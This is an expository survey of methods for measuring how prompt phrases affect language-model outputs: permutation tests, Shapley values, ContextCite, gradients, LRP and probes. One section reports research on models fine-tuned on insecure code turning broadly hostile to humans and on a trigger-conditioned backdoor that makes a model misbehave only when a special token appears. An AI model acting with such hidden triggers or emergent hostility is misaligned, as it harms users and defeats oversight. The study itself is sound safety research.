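The scores also include a good deal of chance variation, because they average absolute differences between individual replies. If reply lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words, two replies to the same prompt differ by 56 words on average, so a word with no effect would score about 56. The researchers found that the highest single-word score usually exceeded the effect of the whole instruction, and suggested that words with opposite effects cancel out. Chance would also contribute to this result,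 because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

### Separating an effect from chance

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, measure how much replies vary anyway and compare the phrase's effect with that. Applied to the pancake request, their test has four steps:

1. Sample 20 replies with the phrase and 20 without it.
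2. Convert each reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compute similarities between pairs of replies. There are 190 pairs within the first group, which show how much replies to one prompt vary, and 400 pairs with one reply from each group.
3. Compute the JSD between the 190 similarities and the 400. This is the effect size.
4. Mix all 40 replies together, split them at random into two groups of 20, and compute the JSD again. Repeat this many times.

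The last step works because the labels "with" and "without" would be arbitrary if the phrase made no difference. The p-value is the share of random splits whose JSD is at least as large as the real split's, with 1 added to both counts. If 4 of 999 random splits meet this condition, p = (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.005. The shuffling reuses the same 40 replies, so it needs no further calls to the model.

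The JSD in this test compares two sets of similarity scores, not two next-token distributions, so its values are not comparable with JSDs between next-token distributions.

Rauba and colleagues use embeddings so that rewordings don't count as changes. For example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give a patient the same advice. However, the test can only detect differences that the embedding represents. If a one-sentence pancake recipe and a full page on pancakes have similar embeddings, the test could miss the effect that the user wanted. The researchers also note that a large p-value means only that the test found no shift in embedding similarities, and the full distributions may still differ.

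Almost any edit shifts some probabilities, so with enough samples nearly every phrase could be statistically significant. The effect size then matters more than a small p-value. Testing many words also requires a stricter threshold, because 20 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average even if none of the words had any effect. This problem comes up whenever a researcher wants a score for each part of a prompt, as in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), which compares distributions of replies for every input token.

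Neither number describes what changed. A researcher can find out by searching the two groups of replies for patterns of tokens that are common in one and rare in the other, and discarding those that could easily be due to random sampling. Suppose "Step 1" and "Step 2" appear together in 18 of the 20 recipes without the phrase and in 1 of the 20 with it. The researcher can read those recipes and conclude that the phrase suppresses numbered steps. This kind of data mining can find patterns nobody thought to look for, whereas Hackmann and colleagues had to choose their text scores in advance. A person still has to decide what a pattern means and whether it matters.

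Researchers can also locate a phrase's effect within a single reply. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a writing tool that turns a phrase such as "funny" into a slider. The slider adjusts next-token probabilities while the model writes, so users can vary the phrase's strength as well as add or remove it. The tool links changes in token probabilities to each control and highlights the text that each phrase influenced. The 12 participants in a user study found it more transparent than ordinary prompting, though this doesn't establish that the highlights were accurate.

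### When phrases interact

Hackmann and colleagues found one clear exception to their usual pattern. When they added "Respond in the form of a long story" to questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the whole instruction usually had a larger effect on word count than any single word in it. They suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen the reply, and that this effect requires the full instruction.

Removing one phrase at a time can be badly misleading, as two cases show. In the first, the prompt contains both "in one sentence" and "keep it to a single sentence", and either alone is enough to produce a one-sentence reply. In the second, it contains "Reply in format K" and "Format K is a single sentence", and neither has any effect without the other. Let v be 1 if the reply is one sentence long and 0 if it isn't.

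| Phrases present | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out effect of each** | **0** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of each** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

When either phrase is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect of 0, as if the prompt contained no instruction about length. When the model needs both phrases, removing either one eliminates the whole effect. Each phrase then has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the two add up to 2, although together the phrases changed v by only 1.

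The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players, fixes the total. Start with none of the phrases, add them one at a time, and record how much v changes when each goes in. A phrase's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the first case, a phrase adds 1 if it goes in first and 0 if it goes in second, for an average of 1/2. In the second case it adds 0 if it goes in first and 1 if it goes in second, which again averages 1/2. For N phrases, the same quantity is

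φ(i) = (1/N) × Σ [average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all sets S of k other phrases], for k = 0 to N − 1

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with none of the phrases. But they are the same in the two cases, and someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs to tell them apart. One of the redundant phrases can go, whereas the other pair has to stay complete. The interaction term separates them:

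v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is −1 for the redundant phrases and +1 for those that have an effect only together. It seems best to report both leave-one-out effects and Shapley values, since the differences between them are informative.

The objection about strange inputs also applies more strongly to Shapley values. They give every set size equal weight, so with 20 phrases, half of the average comes from prompts that contain at most 9 of the other 19. Many of those prompts will be barely readable. Twenty phrases also have about a million subsets, so nobody computes the values for a long prompt by running every subset.

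### Fitting a simple formula to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the cost by removing many sentences at once, at random. They start with a response that the model wrote from a set of source texts, and want to know which sentences led to it. They delete a random half or so of the sentences, compute the probability of the original response, and repeat. They then fit a formula that predicts this probability from the list of sentences present:

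log [p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x_j is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight w_j is the sentence's score. The left-hand side stretches probabilities from the range 0 to 1 over the whole number line, because a sum of weights can fall outside that range.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough for a good fit. Ordinary regression cannot find 98 weights from 32 results, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. Lasso works if only a few sentences matter, which was often true in their tests on summaries and question answering. It would work less well for a prompt in which 50 hints each contribute a little.

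Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. A formula with one weight per phrase fits that case well, but it can't represent an interaction. In the example of two redundant phrases, fitting the formula directly to v on all four combinations, with no penalty, gives each phrase a weight of 1/2. Its predictions for neither, one and both phrases are then 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

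*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out effects, but in this example the leave-one-out effect is 0 and the ContextCite weight is 1/2. When phrases interact, the weights are closer to Shapley values, though the weights and Shapley values differ for larger groups because uniform sampling mostly produces sets with about half the sentences present. For example, if any one of three phrases suffices, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the same kind of fit gives each a weight of 1/4.

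Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge scores by how well they predict the effect of removing sentences. One test removes the highest-scoring sentences and records how far the log-probability of the response falls. Another removes new random sets of sentences and checks whether the summed scores rank the resulting probabilities correctly. Both tests measure what caused the response, which can differ from what supports it. If the model misread a sentence and wrote something false, that sentence should score highly because it caused the false statement, even though nothing in the sources supports the statement.

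*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens with exact Shapley values, but for a much simpler predictor than the language model. For each token in the source text, the method stores an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words are most similar to the text before the response token. It takes a weighted vote among these neighbours, with closer ones counting more, and v is 1 if those that match the response token outweigh the rest. For this kind of vote, the time needed to compute Shapley values grows with the square of the number of tokens, instead of doubling with each added token.

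The researchers report accuracy improvements of 11 to 23% over earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing words to their sources. The method can find where a date or a name in the answer came from, but it is unsuitable for instructions because, in the vote, a source token can raise v only if it is the same as the response token. The phrase "in one sentence" makes the model stop early, but none of its words is the ending token, so it could never get positive credit for that effect. The Shapley values are also exact only for the vote, and the language model's own values may not be similar.

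### How many runs are necessary

Measuring even plain leave-one-out effects takes a lot of compute for long prompts, because a 2,000-token prompt needs 2,000 runs. *AttriBoT* collects ways to approximate these effects with less compute. One is to score large blocks of text first and examine only the important blocks in detail. Another is to run the removals on a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less its scores match those of the model under study. These approximations have no guaranteed error bound.

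Liaw and colleagues prove such a guarantee under an assumption that they call stability. They give each token a dial w that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), using partial blocking of attention for the values in between. The measured output, such as the log-probability of a response, is then a smooth function φ of all the dials. Near the full prompt it can be written as a Taylor series, which is a constant, plus terms with one dial, plus terms with two dials multiplied together (or one dial squared), and so on. Let T_r be the collection of coefficients for terms of order r, and ‖T_r‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if

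‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B)/B^r for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

where α is a function that limits the size of the coefficients. The main theorem uses B = 4. If α(4) is 1, the second-order coefficients have a combined size of at most 1/16 and the third-order ones at most 1/64. Complicated interactions have to fade quickly, and only a few tokens can be involved in large ones.

The algorithm computes the constant and the first-order terms exactly for all tokens at once. It estimates the higher-order terms by turning all the dials together in random directions, which gives some information about every token in each call. For some tokens these estimates are too noisy. Stability ensures that there are few of them, and the algorithm removes those tokens one by one. The number of calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out value to within ε × α(4), with a 99% chance of success, is proportional to

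√log(1/ε) / ε

In this formula, the number of calls doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. An earlier technique from research on training data, adapted to prompts, would need a number of calls proportional to log(n)/ε² for a prompt of n tokens, ignoring smaller factors.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that any algorithm of this kind needs at least as many calls as the formula above gives, up to a constant factor. They consider functions in which the leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of an unknown matrix, and each call reveals only the product of that matrix with a chosen vector. With too few products, the diagonal remains too uncertain to estimate, whichever vectors the algorithm chooses. The proof covers algorithms that learn about the model only through such calls, so a method that examined the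 model's computation directly might be faster.

The constant factors are large. With the proof's values, an error of ε = 1/16 and a 99% success rate require about 19,500 calls, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary run. For a prompt with fewer tokens than that, removing them one at a time would take less computation. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, and the researchers used only 8 random directions per trial in their own experiment. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question from 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer. Removing that item had the largest effect. For the other 11, the estimated coefficients shrank with each order up to the fourth, as stability requires. The experiment covers only one prompt and one very small model, and the researchers had set aside the important item before they checked the coefficients. They describe the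 experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 items may have been faster.

### Training with a sentence and testing without it

A phrase used in training can also affect a model's behaviour after the phrase is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training the finished model further on a small set of maths questions with answers in Spanish, written entirely in capital letters. After training on these examples alone, the model answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and tested the model without that prompt. It almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals.

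The clearest rates come from a version in which half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. With no added sentence, the trained model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish half included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model never replied in Spanish to the test questions. Adding a corresponding sentence to the French half eliminated French replies instead.

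The sentence "You always speak in Spanish" therefore makes Spanish replies more likely when it appears in a prompt, but less likely later on when it appears in the training data. Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model most when the answers are surprising. The sentence already leads the model to expect Spanish, so training puts less pressure on it to speak Spanish in general, and what it does learn may apply only when the sentence is present.

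They also tried the technique on a more serious problem. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can become misaligned in general, for instance by expressing hostility to humans in conversations that have nothing to do with code. The researchers put eight open-ended questions to each model 100 times and used another model to judge the answers. They varied the sentence that accompanied the insecure code during training:

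| Sentence in the training data | Effect on general misalignment |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Large reduction |
| A description of a model whose code often contains a subtle error | Large reduction |
| Nearly the same description, without the error | No reduction |
| A meaningless marker | No reduction |

The third sentence is a placebo that closely matches the second in length, vocabulary and style, and leaves out only the part about errors. Its failure shows that not just any system prompt about code would have worked, which the meaningless marker alone could not have shown. This is stronger evidence that content matters than most deletion experiments provide, because deleting a phrase also changes length and style.

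A sentence also has to fit the training data. In another experiment, the data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model learned to misbehave only when the trigger was present. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was much less effective here. A sentence saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token worked well, even though it didn't name the token.

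Tan and colleagues tested their explanation by creating a new association. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in capitals after "You are Alice." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers, with one of these sentences in front. "You are Bob." suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction. "You are Alice." suppressed capitals less well than the explicit instruction, and the researchers don't know why. The ordinary meaning of "You are Bob." has nothing to do with Spanish, so the result for Bob suggests that a sentence's effect depends on what the model has learned to expect after it.

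Small changes in wording still made a difference that is hard to predict from meaning. Sentences that mentioned malice removed nearly all the general misalignment caused by the insecure-code training, while those that only mentioned being evil were somewhat less effective. A one-line system prompt about code security at test time brought back misaligned answers, although the model had never seen that line in training. The paper gives this prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.

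## Gradients as estimates of a phrase's effect

A removal experiment needs at least one extra run of the model for each word or phrase. A gradient estimates the effect of every token in the prompt from one forward and one backward pass, but only for a very slight change to each token, much smaller than any edit a user could make.

### What the gradient measures

A user can only choose among tokens, but software can change a token's embedding by any amount. Let f be the log-probability of a fixed response. The gradient of f with respect to an embedding is a list of numbers, one for each number in the embedding, and each gives the rate at which f changes as that number rises. If x is the embedding, g the gradient and δ a small change to x, then

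f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.

Software computes gradients with the chain rule from calculus. After an ordinary run, it starts from f and works back through the layers to the embeddings, combining each layer's rates of change with those of the layers above. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the embeddings and takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary runs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation needed to remove tokens one at a time as prohibitive for modern models. Like blocking attention, a backward pass requires access to the model's internals.

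### From gradients to phrase scores

Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, x = (0.5, −0.2), and its gradient is g = (2, 1). There are two simple ways to turn the gradient into a score:

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂²) | 2.24 |
| Gradient times input | g · x = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ | 0.8 |

The gradient norm is the fastest rate at which any slight change to a token's embedding could change f. It is never negative, so it can't indicate whether the token makes the response more or less probable. A high norm also doesn't mean that the token contributed much, because the most sensitive direction may not lead towards any word.

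Gradient times input, g · x, is a signed estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding were set to zero, since δ in the formula above would then be −x. In the example, the token raises the log-probability of the response by an estimated 0.8 nats compared with a zero vector in its place.

To score a phrase, researchers usually add up the scores of its tokens, as in Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial for a tool that displays both gradient norms and gradient times input. If "in", "one" and "sentence" score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4, the phrase scores 1.3 nats. Adding is justified for gradient times input, because the sum is also the estimated effect of shrinking all three embeddings at once. Summed norms have no such interpretation, and they favour long phrases, so twelve tokens with a norm of 0.3 each would outscore a single token with a norm of 2.

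In one example from the tutorial, a prompt for Gemma, a small open model, contained three sample restaurant recommendations, one of which mistakenly recommended onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. The model then told a user who can't eat eggs that quiche was worth trying. The scores were highest for the task instruction, followed by the "Analysis" lines of the samples. The onion soup line ranked first among those lines, which led the developer to the faulty sample. Correcting it fixed the model's answer, but the scores looked largely the same afterwards, so the evidence that the mistake mattered came from editing the prompt.

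### When the output has levelled off

A gradient can be zero even though the input has a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single number as input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0. The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 0 × 2 = 0. But changing the input from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the effect of removal is 1.

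Probabilities level off in a similar way. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. The log-probability of a token changes with its logit at a rate of 1 − p, where p is its probability. In the pancake example, the token that ends the reply had a probability of 0.9 with "in one sentence" and 0.02 without it. If all other tokens count as one alternative, removing the phrase lowers the ending token's logit by 6.09 relative to that alternative. At p = 0.9, the gradient predicts that the token's log-probability will fall by 0.1 × 6.09, or 0.61 nats, but it actually falls by 3.81 nats. The estimate is too low by a factor of about six, even if the gradient predicts the change in the logit perfectly. Researchers can avoid this error by taking the gradient of the logit, but the layers below can also level off.

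### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, takes gradients all the way from the baseline to the actual input. For input number i,

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same as the effect of removal.

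In practice, software averages the gradient at a limited number of points. With five points in this example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a result of 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The error is easy to check because exact integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

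The method also treats interactions differently from a plain gradient. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, stand for how strongly two phrases are present. The function min(1, a + b) then describes two redundant phrases, and a × b describes two phrases that have an effect only together. When both phrases are fully present, each one scores as follows:

| Score of each phrase | Either suffices | Both needed |
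|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Here gradient times input matches the leave-one-out effect, and integrated gradients match the Shapley values. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ, though. For the function min(a, b) with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to a, because a is the smaller number at every point on the line between the baseline and the inputs. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because raising either one alone from zero changes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

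### The baseline and the path

The result depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 gives a score of 0, a baseline of 0 gives 1, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They acknowledge that no token has this embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for unimportance.

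The points in between aren't words either. Halfway along the path, the model receives half the embedding of "sentence", a vector that never occurred in training. The objection about strange inputs therefore applies to nearly the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an alternative to removal tests partly because deleting pixels produces unnatural images, but their method has much the same problem with text.

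They defend the method with axioms, which are properties that any good score should have. One is completeness, and another is that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees the second property. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class of methods. But none of these proofs shows that a language model behaves sensibly on the inputs along the path, which lie between the baseline and the real text.

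Completeness also limits what the method can add for a whole phrase. If a researcher holds the rest of the prompt fixed and shrinks only the embeddings of "in one sentence", the scores of the three tokens add up to f with the phrase minus f with zeros in its place. Two ordinary runs would give that total directly, so the gradients are useful only for dividing it among the tokens.

### Passing the output back through the layers

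Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output, such as a logit, and divides it among the activations in the layer below. It then divides each share again until it reaches the embeddings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP's main principle as conservation, meaning that the shares in every layer add up to the logit. A weighted sum is easy to divide. If a unit computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, the first input gets 6 and the second gets 4.

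Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, also contain operations that are not weighted sums. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for them:

- In attention, the model multiplies each proportion by the information it collects from that position. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor.
- The softmax function turns raw attention scores into proportions. AttnLRP approximates it with a straight line at the current input.
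- Normalisation divides activations by a measure of their overall size. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged. A straight-line approximation here would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant term that belongs to no token.

All of this takes one backward pass with altered rules, so *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

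Unlike ordinary gradients, the scores can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. You and colleagues show this by multiplying 2, 3 and 4. The product is 24 whichever pair one multiplies first, but the rule for products halves the relevance at each step:

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's rule, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP's rule, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
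| Removal (setting the number to 0) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

They also built two versions of a small attention network that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both versions the same scores. The networks had no softmax, which prevents this kind of reordering in an ordinary transformer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters in a real language model.

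*Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap in existing versions of the method for transformers, which ignore positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order. This omission breaks conservation and leaves out any relevance that comes from a phrase's position in the prompt.

### An exact formula for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that a model's calculation for one prompt can be rewritten as a sum with one term per token:

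y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

Here y is the model's final activation, x₁ to x_k are the embeddings of the k tokens, and each J is a matrix. To find the matrices, Golden runs the model on the prompt, then freezes the attention proportions, the normalisation divisors and the gates at their values from that run. The gates control how much of each signal passes through a layer. With these quantities fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. The sum reproduced the final activation with a relative error of about one part in a million. Golden tested Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

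The frozen matrices differ from ordinary gradients. For example, many models use Swish as a gate, which multiplies x by s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2, s is 0.881, so Swish is 1.762. Freezing s at 0.881 gives the linear function 0.881x, which has a slope of 0.881, whereas the true gradient of Swish at x = 2 is 1.091.

| | Slope times input at x = 2 | Predicted change when x falls to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
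| Frozen gate | 1.762 | −0.088 |
| Ordinary gradient | 2.182 | −0.109 |
| Actual function | 1.762 | −0.109 |

The frozen version reproduces the current output exactly, which the gradient does not, but it gets the effect of a change wrong. The gradient predicts that effect correctly when the change is small.

Golden's result therefore supports dividing one output among the tokens of one prompt. It doesn't show what the output would be without the phrase, because removing the phrase would change the frozen quantities. Golden notes that the matrices are very different even a short distance from the original input, and that they must be computed again for every new sequence. If "in one sentence" works mainly by changing which other tokens the model attends to, the formula counts much of the phrase's effect as the contribution of those tokens.

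For any nonzero input vector and any output vector, some matrix turns the first into the second, so the exactness isn't remarkable in itself either. The matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that their strongest components in later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". The Jacobian lens also uses matrices of derivatives to interpret activations in the internal layers.

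### Whole changes of wording

A gradient cannot show the effect of a discrete change of wording. A user cannot make a phrase such as "in one sentence" 1% weaker, only add, delete or replace it, and each of those edits changes the embeddings by a large amount at once. Adding or deleting a phrase also changes the number of tokens, which a small change to an embedding cannot represent. A phrase that is not in the prompt has no embedding there, so it has no gradient.

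When the input is far from the baseline, even the sign of the estimate can be wrong. For example, the gradient of f(x) = (x − 1)² at x = 1.5 is 1. With a baseline of 0, gradient times input gives an estimated increase of 1.5 in the output. But the output is 1 at the baseline and 0.25 at the input, so the input lowers it by 0.75.

Gradients are still useful for screening. A researcher with a 2,000-token prompt could score every token in one backward pass, then remove the 20 highest-scoring phrases one at a time. That list would miss phrases whose effect has levelled off, so it makes sense to also delete some low-scoring blocks of text.

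### Gradients with respect to the model's parameters

All the gradients so far describe the effect of changing the input while the model stays fixed. Researchers also hold a text fixed and take gradients with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They usually differentiate the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss by moving each parameter slightly against its gradient, so the parameter gradient describes how training on that text would change the model.

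This gives a way to estimate how one text affects another. Let g(z) be the gradient for a training example z, θ the parameters, and η the size of the training step. After one step on z, the loss on another example z′ is approximately

loss(z′; θ − η g(z)) ≈ loss(z′; θ) − η g(z) · g(z′)

If g(z) is (3, 4), g(z′) is (4, 3) and η is 0.001, the product g(z) · g(z′) is 24, and the loss on z′ should fall by about 0.024. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up such products over several stages of training. To compare texts regardless of gradient size, researchers use the cosine, which is the product divided by the lengths of both gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and 24/25, or 0.96, in this example.

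The two kinds of gradient relate to different effects of a phrase. For example, an input gradient relates to the effect that "You always speak in Spanish" has in the prompt, while a parameter gradient relates to the opposite effect that it had after training.

### Similar gradients and similar meaning

Two texts that would change a model in similar ways may not mean similar things to it. Earlier work had found that the gradient mostly reflects the format of the answer. LESS, which selects training data by gradient similarity, argued that this similarity goes beyond surface form and identifies examples with the necessary reasoning skills. The question was hard to settle because tests of the same ability often share a format. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, tend to be multiple choice.

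Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the two separately. They took five sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and the output of computer code. They rewrote each set in seven answer formats, which fell into three classes:

| Class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
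| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a standard data format |

This produced 35 datasets, in which the same question could have the answer "True", "B" or a line of JSON. The researchers computed parameter gradients for 64 examples from each dataset, using only the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that shared vocabulary could not by itself make gradients similar. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from the two.

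Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls this average towards zero. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the average by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. In an invented example, a raw average of 0.08 and within-dataset averages of 0.2 each would give a corrected cosine of 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with the same answer format but different questions. It was about 0.0 between datasets with the same questions but formats from different classes, no higher than between datasets that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from the earliest stages of training to the finished chat model.

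The researchers also examined 13,533 examples that LESS had selected for each of three target tests from a pool of about 270,000. Examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice test as in the pool, but still made up only about 3% of the selection, up from 0.9% of the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for a reasoning test, or 1.7 times under another reasonable way of labelling the examples. Short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a test with short answers.

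The experiment is good evidence against reading similar gradients as similar semantic content. Two unrelated questions can have similar gradients because both answers are letters, and the same question asked in two formats can have unrelated gradients. But the experiment covers only English question answering, and most of the answers were a single word, letter or digit, which leaves little room for content to affect the loss. Longer answers might give a different result. Studies of how pretraining documents influence a model's output have found more abstract relationships, but those documents are very different from short fine-tuning examples.

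Sensitivity to format can be useful in a measure of functional meaning. A phrase such as "in one sentence" is an instruction about format, so a measure that ignored format would miss its effect. The researchers also acknowledge that matching the format of the training data to that of a test often improves scores on the test. However, similar gradients do not show that two texts are about the same thing.

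## Reading a phrase's effect in the internal layers

A phrase can change a model's activations well before its effect appears in the reply, or without changing the reply at all. For example, the activations may already reflect "in one sentence" while the model is still reading the recipe request. To find out what the activations reflect, researchers either train a classifier on them or translate them into words from the model's vocabulary.

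### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To test whether a model's activations distinguish requests for brevity from other requests, a researcher could collect 2,000 requests, half of which ask for a short reply in various ways, such as "in one sentence" or "keep it brief". They would then run the model on each request, save the activation at the last prompt position in one layer, train the probe on 1,600 of these activations, and test it on the other 400.

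A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the probability that the request asks for a short reply. If h is (1, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5, the sum in the exponent is 1 and p is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the language model as it was.

Suppose the probe classifies 95% of the test requests correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. The activations contain something that separates the two kinds of request, but it may not be the idea of brevity. If "in one sentence" appears in both the training and the test requests, the probe could succeed by detecting the word "sentence". Testing on phrases that never appeared in training, such as "no more than a line or two", makes this kind of success less likely. A second probe, trained on the average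 of the prompt's input embeddings, shows how accurately the requests can be classified just from which words are present.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

The standard objection to probes has two parts. A flexible probe may learn to compute the property itself from activations that contain little more than the identity of the words. Even if the activations do contain the information, the model may never use it.

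John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed the first part in 2019 with control tasks. These give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "sentence" might always belong to class 3 and "recipe" to class 1. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scores 97% on the real property and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of 7 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the model encodes the property. If it scored 70% on the random labels, the 97% would be much stronger evidence. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were usually more selective than probes with extra layers, and only slightly less accurate.

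Selectivity says nothing about use. For that, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021, which removes the property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product h · w is 2, so subtracting 2w from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product h′ · w is zero, so this probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still detect it along another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then run the rest of the model on the edited activations. They also remove an equal number of random directions to see how much damage the editing does by itself.

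In experiments on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, a probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much removing that property changed the model's word predictions. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of functional meaning without a removal test such as amnesic probing. A null result from amnesic probing is also hard to interpret. If replies stay short after a researcher removes the "brevity" directions at one position, the model may still be using information from the phrase at another position, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

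### From tokens to words and phrases

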